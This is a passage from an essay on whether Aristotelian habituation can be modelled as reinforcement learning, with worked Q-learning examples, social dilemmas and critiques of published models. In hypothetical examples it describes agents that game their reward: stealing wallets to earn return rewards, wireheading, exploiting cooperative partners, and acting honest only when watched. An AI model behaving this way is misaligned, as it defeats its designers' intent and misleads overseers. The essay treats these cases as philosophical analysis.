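# Habituation as reinforcement learning: models of how agents could acquire virtues

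## Aristotle's account of habituation and the basics of reinforcement learning

Habituation is Aristotle's name for the way people acquire a virtue of character such as justice or courage. They repeat just or brave acts until they form a disposition, a stable tendency to act, feel and choose in a certain way across situations. Reinforcement learning is learning from trial and feedback, in which acts that bring reward become more likely. The term also refers to the branch of computer science that builds programs that learn this way. The two ideas look similar, and several researchers have argued that reinforcement learning theory describes habituation. Some have built simulated agents on that assumption. How well the two match depends on the details of both, and Aristotle thought habituation required much more than repetition.

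### The end: eudaimonia

*From Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, a selection in W. D. Ross's English, starts from the question of what people ultimately aim at. Nearly everyone calls this eudaimonia, which means flourishing or living well (Ross translates it as "happiness"). People want it for itself and never as a means to something else. Aristotle thinks it consists in activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life, with enough friends, money and luck to make such activity possible. He specifies activity because a person could possess a virtue while asleep, and nobody would call someone who slept through their whole life happy. Eudaimonia therefore consists mostly in doing virtuous acts, rather than in a reward that follows them. Anyone who wants to represent it as a number for a machine, as the philosopher Jakob Stenseke did for his simulated agents, has to decide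 what to count.

### Virtue from practice

Aristotle divides the virtues into intellectual virtues, which people acquire mainly through teaching, and virtues of character, such as justice, temperance and courage, which they acquire through habit. He points out that the Greek word for "ethical" differs only slightly from the word for "habit".

Aristotle argues that we do not have the virtues of character by nature, though nature gives us the ability to acquire them. A stone falls by nature, and throwing it upward ten thousand times would not train it to rise. People can change through training, so their virtues cannot be fixed by nature in the same way. We had sight before we ever used it, but we acquire the virtues by first exercising them, as people become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre.

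Aristotle says that playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, which is why the craft needs teachers. In the same way, people who face danger and get used to feeling fear become cowards, while those who get used to feeling confidence become brave. He concludes that states of character come from activities that resemble them, and that the habits people form in youth make "all the difference".

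Habituation also makes the actions that build a trait easier to perform. Eating well and training hard make a person strong, and a strong person is most able to do both. Likewise, abstaining from pleasures makes people temperate, and temperate people abstain more easily.

Vigani, in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, remarks that Aristotle's surviving works contain less about the actual process of acquiring virtue than one might hope. Aristotle says that repeated acts, done under guidance from an early age, produce a settled state, but he leaves fairly open how they do so. Reinforcement learning could fill this gap.

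### Doing just acts without yet being just

Aristotle holds that people become just by doing just acts, which means they must do just acts before they are just. In the fourth chapter of Book II he raises the objection that someone who does just acts seems to be just already, as someone who writes grammatically seems to know grammar already.

Aristotle first denies that producing a correct sentence is enough to make someone a grammarian. A person can produce one by luck, or because someone else suggested it. Only a person who writes it from their own knowledge of grammar counts as a grammarian.

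Then he argues that virtue differs from craft in any case. A well-made pot is a good pot whatever went on in the potter, since the goodness lies in the product. With a just act, the condition of the agent matters too. He sets three requirements:

- The agent must know what they are doing.
- The agent must choose the act, and choose it for its own sake.
- The act must come from a "firm and unchangeable character".

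A craft requires only knowledge, but virtue also requires choice and firmness of character. Aristotle thinks that knowledge matters little for virtue and that the other two conditions, which a person gains by often doing just and temperate acts, count for everything.

This resolves the puzzle. An act is just if it is the sort of act a just person would do, so a learner can do just acts without yet doing them in the way a just person does. For example, a child who shares a cake because a parent told her to does the right thing but is not yet just.

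The requirement of choice is strict, because Book III defines choice as deliberate desire for something in our own power. The agent must have thought about what to do and want to do what it decided on. Aristotle says that children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose. A simple learning program that repeats whatever has brought the most reward seems, at most, to act voluntarily as they do.

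Aristotle also describes people who do the right thing without being virtuous. Some obey the law unwillingly, out of ignorance, or for an ulterior reason. In Book X he adds that most people avoid bad acts because they fear punishment, and he wants laws to provide that punishment throughout life. So he accepted that incentives can produce good conduct, but denied that such conduct is enough to make a person good.

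### Pleasure as the sign

When people act the same way, Aristotle thinks an observer can tell their characters apart by what they enjoy. Someone who abstains from bodily pleasures is temperate if they are glad to do so and self-indulgent if they resent it. Someone who stands firm in danger is brave if they do so gladly, or at least without distress, and a coward if they are miserable. Aristotle holds, crediting Plato, that a good upbringing trains people to feel delight and pain at the right things.

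The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Ethics* describes the continent person, who feels a pull toward the wrong act but resists it and generally does what a virtuous person would do. Aristotle does not count this as virtue, because the conflict remains. As Vigani observes, the same outward behaviour can therefore come from different states, so a virtue is more than a habit of behaving, even though it results from habit.

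We can at least use this test on people, since we can often see whether they are enjoying themselves, but it transfers badly to a program. A reinforcement learner receives a number after each act, and one can call that number "pleasure", but the designer put it there. From a positive number after a generous act, we can infer what the designer wanted, but we can't yet infer anything about the agent's character.

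### The mean

In the sixth chapter of Book II, Aristotle defines virtue of character as a state concerned with choice that lies in a mean between two vices, one of excess and one of deficiency. The mean is relative to us, and reason determines it as a person of practical wisdom would. For example, courage lies between cowardice and rashness, and liberality with money lies between meanness and prodigality.

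For Aristotle, hitting the mean in anger or fear means feeling it at the right times, about the right things, toward the right people, with the right motive and in the right way. He rules out simply taking the middle value of some quantity, though that would be easy to program. If ten pounds of food are too much for an athlete and two pounds too little, he says, the trainer will not necessarily order six, which may be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some circumstances call for great anger, and that Aristotle never intended the mean as a procedure for making decisions. Some acts, such as murder and theft, have no mean, because no degree of them is right.

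Aristotle advises people to notice which extreme they lean toward, judging by what gives them pleasure, and to pull hard in the opposite direction, as one straightens a warped stick by bending it past straight. Beyond that, he leaves the decision to perception of the particular case.

### Practical wisdom

This perception belongs to practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to see what a situation calls for and to deliberate well about it. In *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.5, Aristotle says that a person with practical wisdom deliberates well about the good life in general, not just one part of it such as health. Practical wisdom requires knowledge of particulars, which comes with experience, so Aristotle thinks a boy can become a mathematician but not practically wise. It also differs from cleverness, which is skill at reaching any goal, because it requires a good goal, which virtue supplies.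 Virtue also depends on practical wisdom. A naturally bold person without it is like a strong body without sight, which falls harder because of its strength. Full virtue therefore needs both good character and practical wisdom, and a model of habit training alone covers only part of what Aristotle meant by a virtuous person.

### The parts of a reinforcement learner

The standard textbook on reinforcement learning is *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018). One invented example can illustrate most of its small vocabulary. Suppose a simulated agent walks around a town and sometimes finds a lost purse with the owner's address inside.

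A *state* $s$ is the agent's situation as the program represents it, such as "found a purse". An *act* $a$ (computer scientists usually say "action") is something the agent can do in that state, such as returning the purse or keeping it. A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule or set of probabilities by which the agent picks an act in each state. Under one policy, for example, the agent returns the purse with probability 0.6 and keeps it with probability 0.4. If anything in the program corresponds to a disposition, the policy is the natural candidate.

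After each act the agent receives a *reward* $r$, a single number, and moves to a new state. The rule that assigns the numbers is the reward function, and the designer writes it. A designer who gives 1 for returning purses will tend to get an agent that returns them, and one who gives 1 for keeping them will tend to get a thief, by the same learning process. (Designers can also add extra terms to the reward function to guide learning, which they call reward shaping.)

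Rewards may come late, so the agent needs some way to weigh the future against the present. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to 1, does this. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes at once, 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. The agent's objective is to find the policy that makes the expected discounted sum of rewards as large as possible:

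$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots\,\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over everything that might happen if the agent follows $\pi$. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto use the name "reward hypothesis" for the idea that all goals and purposes amount to maximising an expected sum of this kind (they start from the plain sum of rewards). The hypothesis is bold, and Aristotle's just person, who chooses the just act for its own sake, is an obvious hard case for it.

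### One step of learning

The agent does not know in advance which policy is best, so in many methods it keeps a running estimate of the value of each act in each state. Sutton and Barto define this value as the expected return (the discounted sum above) from taking the act in that state and following the policy afterwards. The agent usually picks the act with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another in case the estimate is wrong.

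After each act it corrects the estimate. A common rule, Q-learning, does so like this:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate of the value of act $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the state that follows. The term in brackets is the error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best act available next, minus the value the agent had expected. The *learning rate* $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent corrects with each update.

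Say the estimate for returning the purse stands at 0.5, the agent returns it and gets a reward of 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and no later rewards follow. The new estimate is

$$0.5 + 0.1 \times (1 + 0 - 0.5) = 0.55$$

One act has changed the agent slightly. A second rewarded return raises the estimate to 0.595, and after ten rewarded returns in all it is about 0.83. This looks like habituation, in which many similar acts each have a small effect and together produce a strong tendency.

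Suppose the rewards stop but the learning continues. Each unrewarded return multiplies the estimate for returning the purse by 0.9, so after seven of them it has dropped to about 0.39. If the agent's estimate for keeping the purse is 0.4, and it picks the action with the higher estimate, it starts keeping purses. That is hard to reconcile with a firm and unchangeable character. Many designers avoid the problem by switching learning off once training ends. The agent then goes on returning purses indefinitely, but only because experience can no longer change its estimates, whereas Aristotle's brave person stays brave while continuing to learn.

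### Social dilemmas

Justice and generosity concern other people, so most of the simulations put several agents together in a social dilemma, a situation in which the acts that benefit each individual leave everyone worse off. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first number is player A's payoff and the second is player B's.

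| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same reasoning holds for B, so two self-interested players each get 1, when they could each have had 3 by cooperating.

The tragedy of the commons is the same problem in a group. Each herder who puts another animal on a shared pasture keeps all the profit from it, while all the herders share the damage to the grass. Each herder therefore keeps adding animals, and the pasture is ruined for everyone.

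Repetition can make cooperation the best strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, even for a learner whose only reward is its own payoff. Suppose its partner cooperates first and then copies the learner's previous move. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating forever is worth $3/(1-0.9) = 30$, and defecting forever is worth $5 + 0.9/(1-0.9) = 14$. Mixing the two does no better than steady cooperation. A competent learner that can see the previous round will therefore come to cooperate every time, and an observer who watched only these games might well call it fair-minded.

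But if the agent gets a new partner that always cooperates, defecting earns it 5 a round instead of 3, with no retaliation. If it is still learning, it will in time exploit the partner, even though the designer never told it to be unfair. It had learned to cooperate because that policy had the highest return, and with the new partner defecting has a higher one.

Researchers could use Aristotle's requirements to test a trained agent beyond its original score. They could test firmness by changing the incentives, the partners or the situation and seeing whether the tendency survives. They could test practical wisdom with cases where the usual generous or brave act would be a mistake. Whether an agent chooses an act for its own sake is much harder to test from outside, since a sufficiently well-designed reward could produce the same behaviour. This leaves the question of what would show that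 a trained agent has a virtue and not only a behaviour that someone rewarded.

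## The philosophical case for and against treating habituation as reinforcement learning

Two engineers in Munich, Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, argue that virtue ethics suits machine learning better than its rivals do, because learning is central to it. A machine built on Kant's ethics would need a set of duties, and a consequentialist machine would need a measure of good outcomes, but neither theory requires the machine to have learned anything. Their comparison pairs parts of Aristotle's account with parts of a learning program:

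| In Aristotle | In the machine |
|---|---|
| Practice in acting well | Experience gained by acting in an environment |
| Growth in virtue | Better performance of a task |
| Eudaimonia, the end of action | What the reward function should measure |
| Practical wisdom | A policy learned from particular situations |
| Good people to imitate | Exemplars whose behaviour the machine copies |

### What the mapping argues and what it assumes

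Berberich and Diepold argue for the first pairing. They cite Aristotle's remark that the young lack practical wisdom because they lack experience, and conclude that a machine cannot have practical wisdom until it has learned from realistic data. They prefer reinforcement learning to other kinds of machine learning because the agent acts, changes its surroundings and gets feedback. They note that utilitarianism also involves maximizing a quantity but includes no account of learning.

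This shows at most that a virtuous machine would need experience, not that the experience has to work through reward. People also learn about particulars by watching others, listening to stories and talking over what happened.

The second pairing is an assumption. They write that machine learning improves performance at a task through experience, and that Aristotle's ethics concerns improving virtues through experience. A virtuous machine therefore looks possible "if one equates the task performance with virtuous actions". They don't argue for equating the two, and Aristotle's distinction between virtue and craft counts against it.

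They do not need the argument because they set aside at the start the question of whether a machine has real morality or simulates it. They use "moral" as AI researchers use "intelligent", to describe a way of functioning, and suggest a moral Turing test, which a machine passes if people dealing with it cannot tell its moral behaviour from a human's. This is a coherent engineering standard, but a continent person would also meet it, and Aristotle does not count that person as virtuous.

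The reward function has to supply the moral direction, but Berberich and Diepold describe sources of reward without giving a formula. Other people react badly when we act badly, which works as a negative reward. We also scold or praise ourselves on reflection, and we observe people who act better than we do. Berberich and Diepold argue that pleasure and pain cannot serve as the reward because other animals feel them too, so neither can be a major part of the distinctively human function. They say the major challenge in combining virtue ethics with reinforcement learning is specifying a "eudaimonic" reward signal exactly.

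Some of Berberich and Diepold's boldest conclusions depend on having met that challenge. They say that a machine pursuing eudaimonia would not be prone to wireheading (stimulating its own reward signal directly), and that a temperate machine would not want limitless self-improvement. This may be true of an agent that already has Aristotle's virtues, but an ordinary reward learner adjusts to the reward it receives, whether or not that reward measures what its designer intended. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that designers can only approximate a moral reward function, and that agents may find unintended ways to increase the approximate reward.

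### Virtue as a policy that does not plan

A later model gives virtue a more exact place. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, treat moral reasoning as planning on a limited budget. An agent decides how many people and relationships to represent separately, which they call breadth, $b$, and how many steps ahead to trace the consequences, which they call depth, $H$. In their simplest version the cost is

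$$\text{Cost}(b,H) = \alpha b + \beta b H^p$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants and $p$ is at least 1. The first term is the cost of representing the situation, and the second is the cost of simulating what happens next. On a fixed budget, an agent that considers more people cannot look as far ahead.

Kanwal and colleagues then place each ethical theory in this space. In utilitarianism the budget goes to breadth, and in contractualism it goes to depth for a few people. Virtue ethics has minimal breadth and a depth of zero. The virtuous agent has a learned policy $\pi_\theta$ that maps the state of the world directly to an act, and the parameters $\theta$ hold the dispositions it acquired through experience. Because $H = 0$, the second term of the cost disappears. The agent did its computing earlier, while it was learning.

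This fits part of what Aristotle says. In Book III he remarks that people can choose by calculation when they foresee a danger, but act from their state of character when the danger is sudden. Berberich and Diepold give the modern example of a self-driving car that detects a ball rolling into the street and has no time to consider every consequence of every option.

It fits his account of choice much less well, since an agent with a depth of zero does not deliberate when it acts. One could answer that the deliberation took place during training. An example in *Bounded Morality* shows how that might work, though Kanwal and colleagues use it for a different purpose. A moderator can sanction two extremists, or the two extremists plus a third person who connects them to moderates. Sanctioning all three scores better over two steps (−0.088 against −0.297) but worse over an unlimited future (−0.955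 against −0.634), because the sanctions cause a delayed backlash. A planner that looks only two steps ahead would therefore sanction all three, which is the worse choice in the long run. A policy trained on long-run results could make the better choice without planning, so a depth of zero need not make an agent short-sighted.

Such a policy is weakest in cases unlike those it learned from. Sanderse (2018), in *Does Aristotle believe that habituation is only for children?*, gives the example of a patient person whose companion is half an hour late. Thirty minutes may be too long to wait for a first date but not for a once-in-a-lifetime chance to meet the queen. A person can work this out without ever having waited for a queen before.

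Minimal breadth is also an odd fit for Aristotle. An agent in this model has to treat alike all the people it has merged into one unit, whereas his mean requires feeling and acting toward the right people in the right way. Kanwal and colleagues call their mappings "deliberately schematic" and describe their table comparing the theories as a caricature. The definition works reasonably well as a model of the trained readiness in virtue. An agent closer to Aristotle's would act at once in familiar cases and stop to think in unfamiliar ones. The general framework allows this by letting an agent choose a different depth for each situation, but the definition of virtue fixes the depth at zero.

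### Returning wallets for the reward

Suppose a simulated agent lives in a town where people lose wallets. Its designer gives it a reward of 1 whenever an owner confirms getting a wallet back. After a few thousand finds, the agent returns every wallet it comes across. Has it become honest?

The obvious objection is that the agent keeps returning wallets because of the reward, whereas a just person chooses just acts for their own sake. This difference matters if the agent can also pick pockets. If it finds a lost wallet once every 20 steps, returning them earns it a reward of 5 over 100 steps. If taking a wallet and giving it back takes 2 steps, doing so repeatedly earns it 50, so a learner that discovers this will steal wallets in order to return them.

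An honest person doesn't want more wallets to go missing. Valuing the return of wallets "for its own sake" doesn't rule out theft, because an agent that simply loved handing wallets over might steal them in order to return them. Aristotle's just person chooses to return a wallet because it is just for the owner to have what is theirs, and stealing it first would defeat that purpose. The designer can subtract 10 from the agent's reward for each theft, and the agent will then stop stealing because theft no longer increases its total reward.

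A defender of the mapping can reply that the cause of a disposition differs from the reason someone acts on it. Human learners start with rewards too. Vigani adopts the psychologist Wendy Wood's definition of habit as an association between a cue and a response, which forms as we repeat an act for a reward. Once the habit exists, it can run without the reward. A man whose parents praised him for handing in lost property may hand in a wallet today with no thought of praise, even though the praise explains how he became honest. Similarly, the trained agent may contain no representation of the reward, and if it never happened to try picking a pocket during training, it may never start.

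I think this defeats the quick argument that a rewarded agent cannot be virtuous. It does not settle what motivates the agent, though, since an agent that does not represent its reward might not represent justice either.

Another difficulty comes from experiments, cited by Vigani, suggesting that external rewards can weaken a person's own motivation, and even the behaviour itself. Praise does not seem to have this effect, apparently because it tells learners that they are doing well and does not feel like an attempt to control them. Parents commonly use sticker charts for potty training, but Vigani thinks they should avoid external rewards when teaching a child to say "please" and "thank you", because there they care about more than the words. The basic reinforcement learning model represents both stickers and praise as numbers. If the kind of reward affects whether people come to value an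 act, a model that adds all rewards together leaves out something that habituation depends on.

### Pleasure in the act

Aristotle's learner also comes to enjoy acting well. In *Aristotle on Learning to be Good*, Burnyeat (1980) argues that the learner may believe someone who says an act is just, but has not learned its value for themselves until they love the act for that value and take pleasure in doing it. On this view, enjoying the act is part of grasping that it is good.

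Two points about Aristotle's view are reasons not to identify this pleasure with reward. Wolfsdorf (2020), in *Aristotle on pleasure and energeia*, explains that Plato and his followers took pleasure to be a process of coming to be, while Aristotle took it to be an activity. The difference mattered because both sides agreed that processes of coming to be are not ends and so are not good in themselves. Price (2017) adds, in a lecture handout, that pleasure for Aristotle is not a separate feeling that could be missing from an activity that is good of its kind, or present in a bad one.

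In the wallet agent the connection is entirely accidental, because the designer could just as easily have rewarded keeping the wallets.

One reply is that as soon as it finds the wallet, the trained agent assigns a high value to returning it, before any owner confirms anything, so something inside the agent now favours the act. But that value is still an estimate of future reward. Wood's work, as Vigani reports it, suggests a better reply, because the most effective rewards for building habits are often part of the act itself, such as the pleasure of reading to your children and seeing them enjoy it. A designer could try to build this in by letting the agent reward itself when it recognises that the owner has the wallet back, much as Berberich and Diepold suggest with self-praise. That reward would be harder to separate from the act, but it would depend mostly on the agent's recognition,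 and we would need to know how the agent learned to recognise such things.

### Drill or understanding

Whether reinforcement learning can explain this recognition depends on what habituation trains, which scholars of Aristotle disagree about. On one reading, habituation is drill. Aristotle assigns the virtues of character to the non-rational part of the soul, and some readers infer that the training must be non-rational too. Sanderse reports that the philosopher Joel Kupperman associates habituation with Pavlovian conditioning. Howard Curzer, whose view Vigani discusses, excludes explicit teaching from habituation and thinks punishment and shame drive it, though he also wants learners to discover the right acts for themselves.

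The wallet agent models drill well, but drill is a poor way to acquire virtue. Philosophers of education speak of a "paradox of moral education" because it is hard to see how mindless training could produce someone who thinks critically and acts from their own motives. Sanderse borrows the phrase "conditioned character" for people who have learned to enjoy virtuous acts through praise and blame. He reports that this is not enough, because they also need to notice what matters in a situation and judge whether their own emotional reaction is right.

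Readers disagree about Burnyeat's position in this dispute. According to Sanderse, Nancy Sherman objects that Burnyeat describes a non-rational stage followed by a rational one without explaining how the learner moves between them. Smith (1988) instead reads him as holding that a good upbringing supplies a certain sort of knowledge as well as habits of choice. Burnyeat's claim about pleasure seems to favour Smith's reading, because a child who enjoys an act as just must already have some sense that it is just.

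Sherman's own view is that habituation involves critical thought from beginning to end. A learner makes repeated attempts at a goal, reflects on what went wrong, and adjusts. Because this is learning by trial and error, it may sound even more like reinforcement learning than drill does, but it differs in what the learner gets from a mistake. When the wallet agent gives a wallet to the wrong man, it receives only a 0, whereas Sherman's learner realises that she did not check the photograph. After many zeros, an agent might also find that failing to check the photograph goes with mistakes, but only by correlation.

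Julia Annas likewise denies that virtue is "a matter of being habituated to routine", in a passage Vigani quotes. She accepts that children absorb their virtues from parents, friends and books before they can judge them. Sanderse reports that they can ask only later whether those virtues aim at the good or are merely conventional. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* traces the picture of virtue as mindless routine to imprecise translation of *hexis*, Aristotle's word for a virtuous state, which means an active condition.

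Sanderse extends this kind of habituation to adults. Aristotle says that adults must keep practising what they learned in youth, so the wise still form and confirm habits, guided by wisdom. Sanderse also distinguishes knowing *that* an act is just from knowing *why*, which means seeing how just acts belong to a good life. Habituation gives learners the "that", and later teaching deepens it into the "why". Some habits, such as being toilet trained, produce much the same behaviour each time, while others take many forms, as when a child comforts a friend or gives back a toy. An agent that takes wallets to the address inside them has a habit of the first kind. An honest agent would also act honestly when a shop gives it too much change or when it gets the credit for a colleague's work.

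Prompts show what the drill reading leaves out. Vigani describes how parents teach a child to say "thank you". They say it themselves, then correct the child, and later prompt her, with anything from "What do you say?" to a raised eyebrow. When they prompt her, they don't tell her what to do or give her a treat. She has to work out what she missed and supply it herself. In a reinforcement learning model, the eyebrow could count as a small penalty or as one more observation, but neither captures the reasoning she does to find the right response.

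Reinforcement learning could still have a large role in habituation on the cognitive reading. Vigani compares a virtuous person's perception of a situation with that of an expert athlete. Baseball players at Duke University train in virtual reality by calling each pitch a ball or a strike. After each correct call, the simulation stops earlier in the pitch, so the players have to learn to use earlier cues. This feedback trains their perception, and a reinforcement learner can also learn to pick out features that predict success. The wallet agent could learn to spot a worried person searching the pavement.

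The "why" is much harder to learn through reinforcement learning. Berberich and Diepold admit that a machine with learned virtues would have trouble giving reasons for its actions, especially if it had learned those virtues with a neural network. They treat this mainly as a problem of responsibility, since people the machine harms may be owed an explanation. On Sanderse's account, the machine's virtue would also be incomplete.

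### Practical wisdom as a power

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons grant, for the sake of argument, that an AI could learn habits of good conduct. They reason that habits are regular, so a program might capture them in the form "in circumstances $x$, do $y$ with some probability". They call the result "nice teenager level" morality, after Rosalind Hursthouse's suggestion that we ask what a virtuous adult has that nice adolescents lack.

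Groff and Symons argue that no program could have the adult's practical wisdom. They say it is by definition a power that nobody can turn into a sequence of stimuli and responses, however long or complex. It includes knowing when to break a rule and what to do instead. In one of their cases, someone has promised to water a colleague's geraniums and then gets the chance to hear a band he has wanted to see all his life. A teenager may insist that a promise is a promise, while an adult can weigh the promise against the concert. Another case concerns medical resources, where respect for the patient may conflict with fairness to everyone else. A machine could learn each principle from examples, but it would then need a third set of examples to learn which principle to apply, and perhaps a fourth to rank the third.

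Suppose the wallet agent meets an owner who is drunk, and the wallet contains the key to his car, which is parked across the road. A wise person might give him the money, keep the key until morning and call him a taxi. An agent that has been rewarded for thousands of returns gives him everything, including the key. The designer can add drunk owners to the training, but it will still miss other exceptions, such as a wallet that belongs to a violent man and contains the address where his wife is hiding.

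However, an agent with a learned policy can respond sensibly to a situation it has never met if that situation shares the right features with earlier ones, such as a danger to someone else. Experiments would have to show how far this goes. The regress of training sets is also less serious for a reinforcement learner, because its reward function already puts different goods on one scale. Suppose that returning the wallet and key at once is worth 1, but there is a 10% chance of a crash, which is worth −50. The expected value is $1 - 0.1 \times 50 = -4$. Keeping the key and returning everything the next day is worth 0.9 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent therefore keeps the key, without needing another training set to learn which value to put first.

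Groff and Symons could fairly ask where the 50 came from, since they say that a machine can only give competing principles arbitrary weights. But people also get much of their sense of what matters from their upbringing, and for them the regress presumably ends in trained judgement. Groff and Symons's example from existing technology is Sparrow, a 2022 DeepMind chatbot that followed its rules fairly reliably but could not settle conflicts between them. The limits of one early chatbot are weak evidence about what is possible in principle.

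So their argument depends heavily on its metaphysics, as they say themselves. They think that anyone who believes in practical wisdom must also accept that powers are basic features of the world and do not reduce to regular sequences of events. Someone who thinks that a wise person's brain also turns inputs into outputs in some very complicated but lawful way will not accept this. That reader still faces the weaker objection that nobody knows how to specify training that would produce wise judgement. The concession about habits is also open to question, because it treats habituation as something close to drill. If Sherman is right that habituation trains discernment from the start, there is no sharp distinction between regular habit and irregular wisdom.

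Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, a paper on emotion and character in language models, offers a way to represent one part of practical wisdom. The agent's act is

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, \hat{c}_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the agent's internal state and $\hat{c}_t$ is its own estimate of the context. Part of practical wisdom is the quality of that estimate. Two wallet agents with the same policy could act differently because only one of them has noticed that the owner is drunk. Berberich and Diepold make a similar point about a full bus that an elderly passenger boards. Deciding to give up one's seat is easy, and the difficulty is in noticing that she needs it. Zare does not claim that this covers deliberation as well, and Groff and Symons could reply that knowing which features matter is the very power they have in mind.

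### A theory of formation without an objective

Zare accepts that reinforcement learning, like habituation, changes an agent internally and not only on the surface. The relevant differences between the two are what the learning signal tracks and how the resulting dispositions carry over to new situations. Aristotle gives a programmer little help in deciding what the signal should track, because he offers "a theory of formation, not a ready-made objective function".

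In Zare's model, the mean corresponds to a region $V(c)$, the set of internal states that count as well calibrated in context $c$. Researchers cannot find this region by examining the agent. Someone has to make an ethical judgement about what responding well would be before anyone can measure how close the agent comes. Without that judgement, a stable virtue and a stable vice can look like equally successful learning.

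The wallet agent's reward signal depends on confirmations from owners. If only owners with phones can confirm, and each delivery takes the agent a little effort, it will learn to return wallets to people with phones and leave the other wallets in the street. The designer meant to reward honesty but instead rewarded confirmed returns. Aristotle's doctrine of the mean does not supply the right number. The designer chose both the 1 for a return and the 50 for a crash.

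The mapping can survive this, because reinforcement learning also describes how an agent's tendencies form once someone has chosen the rewards, just as Aristotle describes how character forms once parents, teachers and lawmakers have chosen what to encourage. This similarity may even make the comparison closer. But the same learning rule can also produce a thief, so the fact that an agent learned a trait by reinforcement is no reason to call it a virtue.

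Berberich and Diepold hope to use inverse reinforcement learning to avoid writing the objective by hand. In this method, a program observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward function that most probably explains it. A second program can then train on that function. They consider using Plutarch's biographies and religious texts as records of good people, but judge them too few and too remote from modern life. They instead propose collecting recordings of many ordinary people in test situations. They add that these people would probably behave better than usual because they would know they were being recorded.

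That last point is a problem for the wallet agent. If everyone in the recordings returns the wallet, the data fit both a reward for honesty and a reward for looking honest while others are watching. The two rewards would lead to different behaviour only when nobody is watching, and the recordings contain no such cases. Someone also has to decide whose behaviour is worth copying. Berberich and Diepold suggest that each culture might choose its exemplars democratically, but then the voters would be making the judgement that the reward function was supposed to contain.

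## What studies of human learning show

Whether people acquire moral tendencies through reward is partly an empirical question, and psychologists have studied it using reinforcement learning, the same theory that engineers use. The theory describes two kinds of learning, and only one resembles the drill that some readers attribute to Aristotle.

### Model-free and model-based learning

A model-free learner, such as the Q-learning agent that returned purses, stores only the value it has learned for each act from past rewards, with no record of what the act leads to.

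The psychologist Cushman (2013) explains how such a learner finds its way through a maze. It first reaches the goal by stepping east from the neighbouring square, so that step gains value. The next time it enters that square, the step that brought it there gains value too, because the learner treats the value of the next act as if it were a reward. Value spreads backward until a trail of valued steps leads from start to goal. The learner can then follow the trail even though it cannot predict where any step leads. In Cushman's words, a move "feels good" to the learner, "but it has no idea why". In Sanderse's terms, the learner has something like the "that" without the "why".

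A model-based learner builds a model of where each act leads and what reward is there. It chooses by comparing the predicted results of possible sequences of acts. If its usual route is blocked, it can plan another at once, whereas a model-free learner has to try the alternatives. The drawback is that the computation required grows quickly with the number of acts and situations.

Experimenters can tell model-based from model-free learning with a devaluation test. They train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, take it out of the apparatus, feed it until it loses interest in food, and put it back. A model-based rat should stop pressing, since it can foresee that the lever brings food it does not want. A model-free rat should carry on, because the value attached to pressing has not changed. Cushman reports that rats do either, depending on conditions, which suggests they have both systems,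 as humans do.

A rat that keeps pressing a lever after it stops wanting the reward has a firm tendency, but nobody would say that it presses the lever for the sake of pressing. Mere habit can therefore meet Aristotle's requirement of firmness. Suppose a girl has learned to share her peanuts because her teachers praise her for it. If she still shares after she stops caring about praise, she may be kind, or she may just have a habit. We could find out more by telling her that the boy next to her is allergic to peanuts. A pure habit would lead her to offer them anyway, while someone who shares for the boy's sake would stop. A virtuous person's conduct should therefore continue when they no longer value their own reward, and change when the act no longer does the other person any good.

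### Cushman's account of moral aversion

Cushman uses the two kinds of learning to explain a well-known pattern in moral judgement. If a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, most people would approve of flipping a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Only a small minority would approve of pushing someone in front of it to save the five.

A model-based system compares one death with five and favours the sacrifice whether it requires pushing a person or flipping a switch. A model-free system uses only the value that the act has acquired through past experience. Since childhood, pushing people has usually had bad results, such as a crying victim or a scolding from an adult, while flipping switches has no such history. The two systems therefore conflict over the push but not over the switch.

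Cushman's best evidence comes from a 2012 experiment he ran with colleagues, in which participants pretended to harm the experimenter, for example by firing a fake gun at him or hitting a plastic pipe under his trouser leg. They knew that nobody would get hurt, but their blood vessels constricted, which is a sign of aversion. The reaction was weaker when they watched someone else do the same thing or made similar movements that didn't simulate harm. Since watching should bring injury to mind just as much, Cushman concludes that the aversion is to doing the act.

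Most of the participants had presumably never shot anyone, so they cannot have learned this aversion from their own experience. Cushman argues that people also acquire model-free values by watching others and by being told what happens. He adds that the "act" can be a mental one, such as bringing a rule to mind. Poker players, for example, learn to keep the rule "suppress emotions" in mind during the game and drop it afterwards. If he is right, the dispute over whether habituation is drill or understanding is less sharp, because a parent's explanation could help to train a habit, and the habit could be one of thinking about the right thing.

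Crockett made a parallel proposal the same year in *Models of morality* (2013). She also included a Pavlovian system, which responds to rewards and punishments by reflex.

### Ayars's objections

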